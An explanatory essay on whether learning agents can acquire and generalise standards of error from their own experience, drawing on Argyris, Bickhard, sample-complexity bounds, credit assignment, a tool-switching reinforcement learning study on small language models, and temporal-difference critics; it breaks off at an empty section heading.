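# Can a learning agent generalise its standards of error from its own experience alone?

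## What a standard of error is and what learning it alone would mean

A standard of error is whatever an agent compares its behaviour or beliefs with to judge whether they are wrong. A child learning to count relies on one, and so does a bird practising a song or a program that writes and tests its own code. The standard usually comes from outside the agent's own experience. Evolution produced pain and hunger, teachers mark homework, and engineers write scoring rules. The question is how much of this an agent could do without, and whether it could learn what counts as an error from its own successes and failures, then recognise errors in situations it has never met. Those successes and failures often give it little to learn from, because few of its actions receive feedback and some of that feedback is due to luck.

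A household thermostat has a sensor that reads the room's temperature and a set point that somebody has chosen, say 68 degrees Fahrenheit. It compares the two, and if the room is colder than 68, it switches on the heat until the reading comes back up. The set point is the standard of error. The result of the comparison ("two degrees too cold") is the error signal, which can drive a correction or, in a more sophisticated device, learning. A reference model is a stored model of how things should go, against which an agent compares its performance. In the simplest thermostat, the reference model is a single number. A programmable one might store a schedule, with 60 degrees overnight and 68 by breakfast, and a young songbird stores much more, the memory of an adult's whole song.

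The thermostat cannot revise its setting of 68 degrees. Chris Argyris, in *Teaching Smart People How to Learn*, a 1991 article for managers, used a thermostat to explain the difference between single-loop and double-loop learning. Turning on the heat when the room falls below 68 degrees is single-loop learning. A double-loop thermostat would also examine why it is set to 68 and whether another temperature would heat the room more economically. But economy is itself a standard, so questioning one standard seems to require another. Argyris does not say where the thermostat would get the second one.

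### Three tasks

Suppose the thermostat could learn. It might learn three quite different things about error, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The device might learn which actions fail to meet a standard it already has. In a house with slow radiators, switching on the heat at seven leaves the kitchen at 63 degrees at breakfast. After a few cold mornings, the device switches it on at six. It has become better at meeting the same standard.

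A learning agent might have to extend its standard of error to a new case. If someone moves a thermostat from a living room to a greenhouse or a wine cellar, 68°F may no longer be the right temperature. A year in the living room fits "keep it at 68" and "keep it at 68 where people sit" equally well, so that experience doesn't show which rule to follow in the new place.

Or it might have to acquire the standard in the first place. If the device has a sensor, a heater and a year's log of temperatures, but no set point, it can learn how fast the room cools and predict tomorrow's reading. But nothing in the log shows that 68 is better than 60. The device could take the average as its norm, but then it would be treating whatever has usually happened as correct, and it would keep a badly heated house cold.

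Skill at the cold kitchen task is no evidence of skill at the bare log task. Most of what people call learning from mistakes resembles the cold kitchen task.

### Reward, policy and prior

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI concerned with agents that learn from success and failure. *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz, 2016) examines a small example, a model called Projective Simulation. The model is a network of nodes. An input (a "percept") excites one node, and the excitation passes at random from node to node until it reaches one that stands for an action. In one of the model's games, an attacker tries to break through at points along a line. Before each move the attacker shows an arrow, left or right, and then steps that way. The defender blocks the attack by moving to the same point. At the start the arrows mean nothing to the defender. A learning rule then adjusts the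 probabilities of the network's links to favour the behaviour that succeeded.

The defender's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Here, the policy gives the probability of each action *a* given a percept *s*, written P(*a* | *s*). Before learning, the defender might step left half the time when it sees a left arrow. After enough successful blocks, it steps left nearly every time, so its policy has changed even though the arrows and the moves are the same. A reward is a number that scores an outcome, such as 1 for a block and 0 for a miss, and reinforcement learning is designed to increase it.

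Räz argues that an agent needs control over what it does and has to gain that control by learning, so that designers gradually hand control over to the machine. This seems right about the policy but wrong about the reward. The defender may come to control how it responds to arrows, but whoever set up the game still determines that a blocked attack counts as a success. All the defender learns about error is which actions fail by a given standard.

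A prior is what a learner expects before it sees the data. It may be innate, designed, or left over from earlier learning. Suppose the defender has seen only red arrows and the attacker switches to blue. The rules "go where the arrow points" and "go where red arrows point, and guess at anything else" both fit everything the defender has seen. A defender that ignores colour will carry on blocking, while one that treats every new picture as a new symbol has to start again. Both have had the same experience, so the difference comes from the priors they had before the game began.

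### What "alone" could mean

With these terms in hand, "from its own experience alone" comes apart into at least three conditions.

The agent might have to learn without a built-in reward such as hunger, pain or a score. It would then have to learn from experience which outcomes are bad, as well as which outcomes follow from which actions. The example of the bare temperature log suggests how hard that is.

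The agent might instead have a reward but no prior over generalisations, meaning that it favours no one way of extending past verdicts over another. Such an agent could learn everything about red arrows and still not know how to respond to a blue one. Ludwig Wittgenstein and later Saul Kripke raised a version of this problem about following rules.

Or the agent might only have to do without correction by others, a much milder demand that some animals appear to meet. The blog post *Metacognition, Agency, and Errors* collects stories of animals that respond to their mistakes without being told of them. An orangutan called Siti was about to bite a piece of rattan four leaves down from the tip, when the correct place is three. She paused with her mouth open, looked at the tip, moved up one leaf and bit there. Konrad Lorenz had a goose that walked to a mirror every evening before going upstairs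 to bed. One night he let it in late, and it ran straight up the stairs, stopped, came back down to the mirror, and then went up again.

These are anecdotes, and a commenter on the post objected that such cases cherry-pick whatever looks human in animal behaviour. The goose may just have been resuming an interrupted habit. Even if both stories are what they seem, they only show animals correcting errors. Siti noticed without help that she was off by one leaf, but we aren't told how she acquired the three-leaf rule, and she may well have picked it up from other orangutans.

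So the answer may depend on which condition we use. An animal that gets hungry, is born expecting similar things to behave similarly, and never meets a teacher is alone only in having no teacher. Someone who reports that an agent learned to spot its mistakes "by itself" may mean only that nobody corrected it.

### Error that the system itself can detect

At a minimum, the agent needs some way to detect that something has gone wrong. The philosopher Mark Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, makes this a requirement for any theory of how inner states come to represent the world.

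Bickhard criticises the idea that a state represents whatever it regularly corresponds to. If cows set off a state in some animal, and a horse also sets it off on a dark night, this idea gives no reason to call the second case a mistake, because the state could simply mean "cow, or horse on a dark night". Jerry Fodor proposed that the horse case is a mistake because horses would never set off the state if cows did not, whereas cows would set it off even if horses never did. Bickhard objects that this proposal, even if it works, only helps an observer who can already see the cow, the horse and the state inside the animal. The animal cannot inspect those dependencies, or the evolutionary history that other theories use to fix what a state is supposed to represent.

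Bickhard therefore asks that error be not only possible but also "system detectable", meaning that the agent doing the representing can detect it. An error that only an onlooker can see cannot guide the agent's actions or its learning. Any "learning" without such detection is, in his phrase, "pre-formed or pre-designed".

If an old sceptical argument is right, this requirement is impossible to meet. The sceptic says that to find out whether one of my beliefs is false, I would have to compare it with the world. But all I have of the world is more beliefs, so I can only check beliefs against other beliefs. Bickhard, in *Interactivism*, first answers that something must be wrong with the argument, because creatures evidently do learn from error. This is a reason to look for a false premise, but it does not show which premise is false.

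Bickhard (2001), in *Critical principles*, holds that the sceptic's argument is valid but unsound because it falsely assumes that representation is a kind of correspondence. On his account, the basic form of representation is anticipation. A frog's control system indicates that a certain routine is currently available (flick the tongue and eat) and that running it will lead to one of certain internal states. The indication can be a bare pointer that doesn't describe the state it points to. When the frog runs the routine, it either enters one of the indicated states or does not. Either result is a fact inside the frog that can guide what it does next, and the frog doesn't have to compare a picture of the world with the world to get it.

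This works only if the outcomes are internal. If the frog had to anticipate *a fly in the stomach*, it would first have to represent flies and stomachs, and the account would be circular again.

Bickhard's test seems to answer the claim that no agent can ever detect its own errors, but it has a drawback, which can be seen in the case of the frog. Frogs snap at flies and, in the philosophers' example, at small metal pellets too. Bielecka and Miłkowski's *Representationalism and Rationality* quotes a passage in which Fodor compares the frog with Macbeth. Macbeth sometimes starts at a dagger that is not there, but he can recover from the mistake, whereas Fodor holds that frogs have no way at all of telling a fly from a pellet. If the frog swallows a pellet and then enters exactly the state it enters after eating a fly, everything it anticipated has happened, so by Bickhard's test it has detected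 no error. Bickhard would not see this as a problem, since on his view the frog represents an opportunity to flick and eat, not a fly.

Real frogs may do better. Bielecka and Miłkowski say only that frogs may lack the ability, if Fodor is right about them. A frog that felt discomfort an hour after swallowing the pellet would have something to learn from, though it would still have to connect the discomfort with the right snap. Either way, the standard an agent learns from its own failures can be no finer than the differences that show up in its outcomes.

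Biologists can describe an animal as making a mistake even when it registers nothing wrong. In *Getting it Wrong*, Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2025) discuss the domestic hen that tries to hatch a golf ball. The hen is healthy, but it lacks the means to tell golf balls from eggs. They count its behaviour as a mistake because it departs from a standard of correctness for that kind of creature and threatens, however remotely, its reproductive success. They add that most animals will never recognise themselves in a mirror, and that many butt at the supposed rival and can never unlearn this. It is debatable whether an error that the animal cannot detect is really an error *for the animal*, but this hardly matters for learning. If a golf ball produces no outcome that an egg would not, the hen cannot learn the difference from experience.

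Bickhard's condition may instead be too weak, since the thermostat also detects a mismatch. Bielecka and Miłkowski point out that some control systems revise their models by plain negative feedback, which need not involve any sensitivity to what the model represents. They think a system has to check its model against several sources of feedback for consistency in order to monitor the model's accuracy, though such checks have problems of their own. Bickhard denies that a network trained merely to sort patterns can detect its own errors, because it does not treat its inputs as being about anything. Räz's defender is harder to classify, because it acts, and when its block fails, the missing reward can change its policy. It seems that the defender can detect error in the sense that learning requires, while its standard comes entirely from the designer. A system must be able to detect error to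 learn from it, but that ability does not settle who or what supplied the standard.

### What a failure leaves open

According to Bickhard, when an interaction doesn't go as anticipated, at least one of the assumptions behind it was false, but the failure doesn't identify which.

An example from Bielecka and Miłkowski illustrates this. Alice, a student, is waiting at a bus stop that is just a pole, with no timetable. She remembers that the direct bus to the university usually comes at 9:05, but she doesn't know that the operator cancelled the service the day before. They use the example to argue that Alice is perfectly rational and merely misinformed. It also shows that at 9:20 she can't tell why the bus hasn't come. The bus may be late, she may have the time wrong, the stop may have moved, there may have been an accident up the road, or the service may have ended for good. Each possibility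 calls for a different change in what she does tomorrow, but she sees the same empty road in every case.

Intelligent people with plenty of feedback get stuck at this point. Argyris describes a team of management consultants whose manager thought they had delivered less than they promised, even though the client was largely satisfied. The manager spent about three hours discussing his own mistakes with them, then asked about theirs. They replied that the clients had been arrogant and the managers badly prepared. Argyris allows that there may have been some truth in this, but objects that they never tested any of these explanations. The best proposal any of them could offer was that the team should "promise less".

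That proposal would work in a sense, because changing either the standard or the performance can close the gap between them. But if an agent can revise its standards as well as its actions, either could be at fault when the two disagree, and the error signal alone does not determine whether the agent should improve its performance or lower its standard. A plain thermostat avoids this ambiguity because it cannot change its set point, which is one advantage of a fixed standard.

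Bickhard faces the difficulty when he tries to explain how people acquire standards. He proposes that knowledge of what counts as an error grows by variation and selection. An agent tries out ways of doing things and drops those that fail, and in time it does the same with its criteria for failure. Some errors don't depend on criteria that people create. For example, someone who tries to walk across a chasm will generally not reach the other side. In other areas, such as styles of music and painting, people create the criteria, partly for the pleasure of avoiding the errors they define. And in some matters the choice of goal is not open to error at all. It is hard to want the wrong flavour of ice cream, for example, though one can fail to get the flavour one wanted.

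The part of Bickhard's account most relevant to learning alone concerns values, which he defines as goals that one level of a mind sets for the level below it. He argues that new values tend to be ones the lower level already satisfies, because they "unfold" what was implicit in it. An agent that derives its standards from its own behaviour will therefore mostly find that it meets them. Bickhard recognises this problem, and his remedy is conflict, either between two values or between a value drawn from one part of the agent's behaviour and another part of that behaviour. Like the consultants, but without a manager, the agent must then change the behaviour, change the value, or narrow the value until it no longer covers the case. Bickhard grants that the adjustment may be neither successful nor rational.

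Only the chasm keeps the process in check, and it does not always do so. Bickhard's theory rests on the idea that a process serves a function if it helps to keep the whole system going, as the heat of a flame keeps the flame hot enough to burn. The agent did not learn this standard. It works much like a reward, though it is not one in the technical sense because nobody has attached a number to it. If this reading is fair, Bickhard has shown how an agent might build many standards without being told what they are, starting from one that was already in place.

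This also assumes a fairly dependable world. If Alice knows that her bus comes on nine mornings out of ten, its absence one morning need not mean that any of her assumptions was false. She would have to wait for it on many mornings before she could learn much from its absences.

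## How much a rare and noisy signal can teach

How many mornings Alice would need depends on how exactly she wants to know how reliable the bus is. Suppose she had no idea that it comes nine times in ten and tried to find out by waiting for it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives a number of mornings that is enough whatever the true figure. It applies to any agent that tries the same thing *n* times in the same circumstances, where one attempt doesn't affect the next, and takes the fraction that succeeded as its estimate of the chance of success. The estimate will lie within a margin ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

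*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05. The natural logarithm of 40 is about 3.69, and dividing it by 0.005 gives a little under 738. So Alice would need 738 mornings at the bus stop, which is about two years if she goes every day.

Because the formula squares the margin, a more precise estimate takes many more trials. Halving the margin to 0.025 raises the number of trials to 2,952, whereas going from 95% to 99% confidence at the original margin raises it only to 1,060. A margin of 0.25 needs only thirty trials, and would be enough to distinguish a bus that nearly always comes from one that hardly ever does.

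The inequality allows for the worst case, so an agent often needs fewer trials. If the true rate is near 0.9, the usual bell-curve approximation gives about 140 trials for the margin of 0.05, and Alice could stop after five months. For a rate of one half it gives about 385 trials, and in both cases she would learn only the rate for that one bus.

### Too many situations to count separately

Most agents have to act in more than one situation. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining or whether it is a weekday, distinguish 2^20 situations, or 1,048,576. An agent that treats each one separately needs 738 trials in each, about 774 million in all, to learn how well a single action works. At one trial a second, that takes more than 24 years. Even then, each estimate has up to a 5% chance of being off by more than the allowed margin, so some 50,000 of them could be wrong.

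No agent can learn like this, so it has to let what happened in one situation count as evidence about others. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, show how much this helps. Suppose a learner considers only a finite set of rules, F, and after *T* examples picks the rule that made the fewest mistakes on them. On new examples from the same source, the chosen rule's expected error rate will exceed that of the best rule in the set by an amount that shrinks roughly as √(log|F| / *T*), where |F| is the number of rules. This amount does not depend on the number of possible situations, which could be infinite.

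By an extension of Hoeffding's calculation, about 3,500 examples are enough to estimate the error rate of every rule in a set of a million to within 0.05, with 95% confidence in all the estimates together. That is less than five times the number needed for a single rule.

The saving disappears if the learner does not restrict the set of rules it considers. There are 2^1,048,576 ways to sort the million situations into right and wrong, and the same calculation for all of them gives about 145 million examples. So an agent with no prior over generalisations, one possible meaning of learning "alone", gets almost nothing from the theory. Foster and Rakhlin describe the set of rules as an encoding of prior belief. The mathematics does not supply this set or guarantee that it contains a good rule. If all the rules are bad, the learner will still find only one that is nearly as good as the best of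 them.

The formula also overstates how well an agent that has to act can learn, because it assumes that the learner sees the right answer to every example, whatever it guessed. A doctor who prescribes a treatment sees what that treatment did, but not what the other one would have done. Suppose the doctor tries two treatments on one patient each and from then on prescribes whichever worked. If the better treatment happened to fail and the other worked, the doctor will never use the better one again, and so won't discover the mistake. To avoid this, an agent must sometimes choose an option that looks worse to find out whether it is. Foster and Rakhlin point out that fitting the data as well as possible is close to the best strategy for prediction but not for making decisions.

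### When success is rare

So far every trial has produced a verdict. If only one attempt in twenty does, the agent needs 14,760 attempts to get the same 738 verdicts. This slows its learning, but it still makes steady progress.

An agent learns less when it almost never succeeds. If each attempt has one chance in a thousand of success, the agent needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding even once. Until its first success, everything it has tried has failed equally, so it has no reason to prefer one way of behaving to another. It can't conclude that the task is impossible either, since a hundred failures in a row show only that the success rate is probably below about 3%.

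Success by chance quickly becomes rare as a task gains steps. Consider a lock that requires ten choices in a row, with ten options for each. A random sequence opens it with probability 1 in 10^10. Trying one new sequence every second, a person would need about 158 years on average. If the lock confirmed each correct choice immediately, each choice would take at most ten tries. The lock would then open within 100 tries, which would take less than two minutes at the same rate.

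Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, used a bigger version of this example, a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A blind search would take about fifty billion billion tries. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about five hundred are enough. Simon thought that people search for a mathematical proof in a similar way. They try a transformation, see whether the result looks like progress, and follow it further or drop it. He held that such a search is selective only because of feedback from the environment or previous experience with similar problems.

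Both sources have to exist, and safe makers try to prevent clicks. An agent that hears a click also has to know that it means progress. If it doesn't know this and counts only opening the safe as success, it could confirm what the clicks mean only by opening a safe, which is what the clicks were supposed to help it do. It would need to have learned about clicks on easier safes, or to have started with some inclination to follow them. A click is useful to the agent only as a standard of error for a single step, and whether the door opens does not provide that standard.

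*Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a deliberately hard test for an algorithm called HOMER. The test is a "diabolical combination lock" with ten actions at each of a hundred steps, which random play opens with probability 10^-100. No agent could solve it by waiting for a lucky success, so an algorithm has to find some structure in the lock before it is ever rewarded.

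### Which step was wrong?

When a sequence of ten choices fails to open a lock, at least one of them was wrong, but the failure does not show which. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, posed this credit assignment problem for programs that play chess or write other programs, where one success or failure follows a very large number of internal decisions. He quotes Allen Newell, who doubted that "win, lose, or draw" contains enough information about a whole game for a program to learn anything in the time available. The doubt is reasonable, because a result with three possible values carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, and Minsky imagines a game that involves a million decisions.

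Newell's remedy was to break the problem into goals and subgoals, so that each game yields many successes and failures instead of a single result. Another remedy is to learn a critic, which estimates how well things are going partway through.

Minsky's example of learning without such help is a program by R. M. Friedberg. It wrote 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer, to do things like combining two bits in storage. It generated a program at random and ran it, and each success made the instructions in that program more likely to appear again in the same places. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. A later version, with several changes and some useful instructions supplied at the start, was only a little worse than chance.

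The program's designers took the improvement as a sign that the learning mechanism worked, but Minsky thought the changes had merely made the search more random, which brought its performance closer to chance. He thought the problem was that an instruction is good or bad only as part of a group, so it makes little sense to reward instructions one at a time. Friedberg's machine had a clear standard and prompt, accurate feedback about whole programs, but it would still have done better without learning.

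A single verdict on a whole attempt can be a poor guide to its individual steps. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time gets all ten right in only 35% of its attempts. The average failed attempt contains about one and a half wrong steps, so an agent that penalises every step after a failure also penalises eight or nine correct ones. Language models that use software tools have this problem on longer tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for such models, describes how one wrong tool call at the third turn can bring the same penalty on dozens of correct later actions.

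Yet an agent can learn from blunt feedback if it gets enough of it. The essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* explains how one family of methods, called policy gradients, works without identifying which action earned the reward. These methods credit all the actions that came before it. Many of those actions don't deserve the credit, but over many attempts good actions appear before rewards more often than bad ones do, and the undeserved credit cancels out. Crediting every action makes learning much noisier, and the agent has to face the same sort of situation many times for the cancelling to work. An animal or a person may not get that many chances.

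Kühn and Stamatescu give a demonstration in *Learning with incomplete information*, using a simple network that sorts strings of a hundred values, each plus or minus one, into two classes. A second network of the same design, the teacher, had fixed weights and determined the right answers. The student network classified ten strings at a time and then received only the fraction it had got right, with no feedback on individual strings.

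The student's learning rule had two parts. After each string, the student strengthened the connections behind its answer, whether right or wrong. After each batch, it went back over all ten strings and weakened those connections in proportion to the error of the whole batch. Starting from a 50% error rate, equivalent to guessing, the student could eventually learn the teacher's rule perfectly, depending on the balance between strengthening and weakening. In simulations with a strengthening-to-weakening ratio of 0.125, the error kept falling. At 0.120, it fell for a while, then jumped back to almost 50% and stayed there.

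So Newell's doubt was too strong as a general claim. But the conditions favoured the student. The count of errors was exact and unaffected by luck, and the student had the same design as its teacher, which guaranteed that a perfect rule was among those it could learn. The result also shows that two learners with identical experience and almost identical learning rules can end up at opposite extremes.

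### The jammed key and the changed lock

Someone waiting at a bus stop can't tell a late bus from a cancelled one. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a game around this kind of ambiguity. The game combines noise, rarity and credit assignment. They had in mind language-model agents, which often can't tell whether an action failed because of bad luck or because something has changed.

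The player is in a room whose exit is blocked by an obstacle, such as a locked chest. Two tools lie beside it, say a key and a hammer. In most games the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In some games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing". The player gets a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a limited number of moves and 0 otherwise. The game tests nine such pairings of an obstacle with its usual tool and includes thirty more that it doesn't test.

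If the lock has changed in a fraction *v* of games, then after *k* failures of the key an ideal player believes that it has changed with probability

*v* / (*v* + (1 − *v*) 0.2^*k*).

The term 0.2^*k* is the chance that a good key jams *k* times in a row. For *v* = 0.05, the probability is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. A player with one try left should use the hammer once the probability passes about 44%. After one failure, the key would still open the chest 63% of the time and the hammer only 21%. After two, the hammer would open it 57% of the time and the key about 35%. The hammer is then the right choice but still fails 43% of the time, so one failure is poor evidence against that choice.

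Estimating a single success rate took hundreds of trials, but two failures are enough here because the ideal player already knows that there are only two possibilities, that a good key works four times in five, and that one lock in twenty has changed. An agent that had to learn those figures for itself would again need to count results, over hundreds of chests.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues taught this knowledge to small language models by training each one from scratch on 9 million games played by a scripted player that knew the figures. The player hedged, switching tools with a probability equal to its belief that the lock had changed, so it chose the hammer 57% of the time after two failures. The models learned to hedge almost identically, with a 22% probability of choosing the hammer after one failure and 56% after two.

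The experimenters then trained the models further by reinforcement learning, with the reward for leaving the room as the only feedback. The models became more decisive in both directions rather than more stubborn, even though the key usually works and they had therefore used it in most rewarded games. The share on the hammer fell from 22% to 10% after one failure, when switching is premature, and rose from 56% to 77% after two. For rules that change 30% of the time, where one failure is enough reason to switch, the share after one failure rose from 67% to 84%. On new problems, the training closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible play.

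### Counting the successes

These results depended on how often the models already tried the hammer at the right moment. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied this by changing the training games. In a chosen share of them, a second scripted player kept using the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to matter. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions made after two failures, nine of ten runs learned it, provided that training compared attempts in small groups. When it appeared in at most 1 of 232, none of 90 runs did. In those runs, the reward kept reinforcing the key, which cut the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half.

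This is because training assigns credit by comparing each attempt at a problem with the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. If one of four attempts wins, the average is 0.25, so the winner gets +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. If all four fail, every attempt is average and nothing changes. The model can therefore learn to use the hammer from a group only if at least one attempt in it uses the hammer and wins.

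One can calculate from the original model, before any reinforcement learning, how many groups in a run should contain such a win. Across 400 runs, the model had an even chance of learning to switch when about 35 successful groups were expected. It learned in one run in ten when about 10 were expected, and in nine in ten when about 80 were.

The number of winning attempts is a worse predictor of learning than the number of groups containing one. One set of runs made 102,400 attempts in groups of 256 and found the hammer about as often as runs with groups of 4 or 16. Only one run in ten learned, compared with nine in ten with the smaller groups, because a second winner in the same group adds little. The number of distinct problems is not a reliable predictor either, since all ten large-group runs learned when the model met the same 400 problems eight times each.

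The count also explains the 90 runs that learned nothing. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues went back to the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions and raised the training budget to four and eight times the original. Of 20 runs, 15 learned it, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. The models could discover the switch but had not had enough chances to do so in the earlier runs. By the same count, a run would need about forty times the original budget to have an even chance of learning a switch ten times rarer.

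With a fixed budget, nine of ten runs learned when they trained continuously, but only three of ten learned when the experimenters split the budget into eight fresh starts. Each restart discarded any progress the run had made towards its first successes.

### What spread, and what was already there

In the main experiment on rarity, most runs learned either all nine rules or none, which is the most interesting result for an agent that has to extend what it has learned. A rule counted as learned if the model's probability of switching tools after two or three failures rose by more than five percentage points. Of the 210 runs, 138 learned no rules, 53 learned all nine, and 19 fell in between. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points.

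So a general rule, such as "when the usual tool keeps failing, try the other one", can spread to cases that the agent has never tried under reward. Successes with chests seem to have counted towards ice walls too. If the agent had needed to collect its 35 successful groups separately for every obstacle, it would have been in the position of the learner with a million situations.

The connection was already available to the model, however. All 39 rules in this world have the same form, with an obstacle, its usual tool, and an alternative that is the usual tool for something else. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that the models had learned switching as one skill shared across these rules, so that success with any obstacle strengthened it for every obstacle, but they have not looked inside the models to check. The 9 million games also very probably contained some early switches on the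 obstacle in the "untried" case, played by someone who knew when to switch, so that case was untried only in a limited sense.

The standard itself did not change, either. Before and after training, success meant leaving the room in time, whatever the obstacle. The models got better at judging when a failing tool has become the wrong tool, and one could fairly call that a new standard of error for the single step. But they developed it from a fixed reward and a prior that the experimenters had written for them. A model that had met chests and ice walls as unrelated puzzles might have had to learn each one from scratch, though the experiment did not include such a model.

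How far the numbers apply beyond this game is uncertain. The same count predicted learning under twelve changes to the training method, over 910 runs with models of 1.3 million to 85 million parameters, which is good evidence that the result isn't specific to one set-up. But the threshold varied. Lower learning rates, for example, could double or triple the number of successful groups a run needed, and a formula fitted to some of the settings failed to predict the threshold for settings outside their range. All the models were tiny by current standards, all the training used one family of algorithms, and there were only two tools to choose between. A real agent whose usual method has stopped working may have thousands of alternatives, most of them useless, and may never try the right one.

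Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues began testing a more realistic case with OLMo-3-7B, an openly available language model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text. After one failure, the model switched tools 95% of the time when its expectation about the usual tool was weak and 74% when it was strong. But it won only 60% of the games in which nothing had changed, mostly because it made illegal moves, so the researchers could not yet train it on the game or count its successes.

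## How rare outcomes become an internal critic

An agent that gets no feedback until the end of a task could learn a critic, which estimates its progress along the way. The agent learns the critic from final outcomes, and once the critic is accurate enough, the agent can use it to detect a mistake before anything bad has happened. The standard way to train a critic is temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate by comparing it with the estimate made one step later.

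### Five states in a corridor

In a simple example, an agent walks along a corridor of five places, or states, from the first to the fifth. It gets a reward of 1 when it leaves the fifth through the exit, and no other step earns a reward. For each state *s*, the critic keeps a number, V(*s*), that estimates the reward still to come from that state. All five numbers start at zero.

After each step, the agent computes the temporal-difference error:

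*d* = *r* + *g*V(*s*′) − V(*s*).

Here *s* is the state the agent has left, *s*′ is the state it has entered, and *r* is the reward for the step. The discount *g* makes later rewards count for less. If *g* is 0.9, a reward one step away is worth nine tenths of an immediate one. V(*s*) is the prediction from before the step, and *r* + *g*V(*s*′) is a better-informed prediction because it includes one step of real experience. A positive *d* means the outcome was better than predicted, and a negative *d* means it was worse. The agent adds a fraction of *d*, called the learning rate, to V(*s*). If the learning rate is 1, *r* + *g*V(*s*′) replaces the old prediction.

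On the first pass, the first four steps change no values, since each leads from one state worth 0 to another. The step through the exit gives *d* = 1, so the fifth state is now worth 1. On the second pass, the step from the fourth state to the fifth gives *d* = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The value spreads back by one state per pass, and after five passes the states are worth 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. From then on, every forward step gives an error of zero.

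Suppose the agent steps back from the third state to the second. It receives no reward, penalty or comment, but *d* = 0 + 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81, which is about −0.15. The agent has had only five rewards, all at the exit, and it now has an error signal for a move in the middle of the corridor that it had never made before.

The agent could learn the same five values from a single reward by storing its first walk and replaying it four times in memory, since each replay makes the same updates as a real walk. But it does need that first reward, because every value and every error is zero until the agent has left by the exit once. A critic for a ten-choice lock is equally useless until the lock has opened.

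*d* can also train the policy. In an actor-critic system, a second component, the actor, chooses the actions. A positive *d* makes the chosen action more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. The agent therefore doesn't have to wait to see how late it reaches the exit before it can learn not to step back.

A learning rate of 1 works here only because the exit always gives a reward. If it gave one 80% of the time, the fifth state's value would be 1 after every success and 0 after every failure. A rate of 0.1 averages over many passes, so the value settles around 0.8 and is typically off by about 0.09. But learning is much slower at this rate. Even when the exit always gives a reward, the first state's value takes 47 passes to get halfway to 0.656.

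Whether the backward step counts as an error also depends on the discount. With *g* = 1, a reward is worth the same however late it comes, so all five states would end up worth 1 and the step back would produce no error. Whoever set *g* to 0.9 had already decided that delay is a mistake, so the agent did not learn this from experience.

### States the critic has never visited

A table with one number per state has no estimate for a sixth state. For larger tasks, engineers replace the table with a function, often a neural network, that computes a value from features of the state. The function uses the same adjustable numbers, called weights, for every state. So when the agent uses *d* to change the weights and correct the estimate for one state, the estimates for similar states change too, including states the agent has never been in.

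A straight line is the simplest such function. The line that best fits the five values in the corridor rises by about 0.086 per place. If the agent starts one place further back than usual, the line gives that place a value of 0.56. The correct value is 0.59, so the critic is fairly accurate in this new case.

But the line fails if builders extend the corridor five places past the exit, to a dead end. It gives the dead end a value of 1.42, although nothing in this world can be worth more than 1. The correct value is again 0.59, since the agent would have to walk five steps back to reach the exit. For an agent one place past the exit, this critic gives a higher value to carrying on towards the dead end (1.05 after discounting) than to turning back (0.89). The line fits the five visited places about equally well in both cases, and those five values don't show that it can be trusted in only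 one direction.

An agent that is free to explore can correct its overestimates. If it overrates a path that leads to a dead end, it can follow the path, get no reward, and lower its estimate. An agent that learns only from a fixed record, such as a hospital's log of past treatments, can't test its estimates this way. If its critic overrates a treatment that no doctor in the log ever gave, the log contains no outcome to correct the estimate.

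Overrating is also more likely than underrating when the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.15 on average. Many critics use the highest estimate among the next actions to set the target for the current one, so the excess passes back along the chain just as the reward did in the corridor. If every action in a long task is worth 0 but each state adds an excess of this size, the estimates build up to about 1.4 with a discount of 0.9.

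A worse failure can happen because the critic learns from its own guesses. In a standard textbook example, two states share a single weight *w*, and the critic estimates their values as *w* and 2*w*. The first state leads to the second, and there are no rewards, so the correct value of both is 0. Suppose *w* starts at 0.01, with a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. After a step from the first state to the second, the error *d* is 0.9 × 2*w* − *w*, or 0.8*w*, and the update multiplies *w* by 1.08. Raising the first estimate raises the second by twice as much, so the next error is larger. After 100 such updates, *w* is about 22.

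The problem in this example can be fixed by also learning from what happens after the second state. If the task ends there with no reward, each update at that state multiplies *w* by 0.6. One of these for every six updates at the first state is enough to bring *w* down to zero, but one for every seven is not. So a critic can learn from its own guesses if real outcomes correct them often enough at the right states, which is harder to arrange when feedback is sparse.

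Engineers can reduce overestimation in several ways. They train two critics and use the lower estimate, or they hold the target estimates fixed for a while so that errors do not keep pushing the estimates up. When the agent learns from a fixed record, they may also lower the value of any action that rarely appears in it. These measures help, but the value of an untried action remains unknown. Treating unfamiliar actions as bad is a prior assumption, and it is sometimes wrong. In medical records, for example, the best treatment may be one that no doctor tried.

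An agent can also learn without a critic. In the game with the key and the hammer, the group average replaced the critic's prediction. This average cannot be wrong about unvisited states, but the agent loses the signal for single steps.

### A brain signal that follows mistakes

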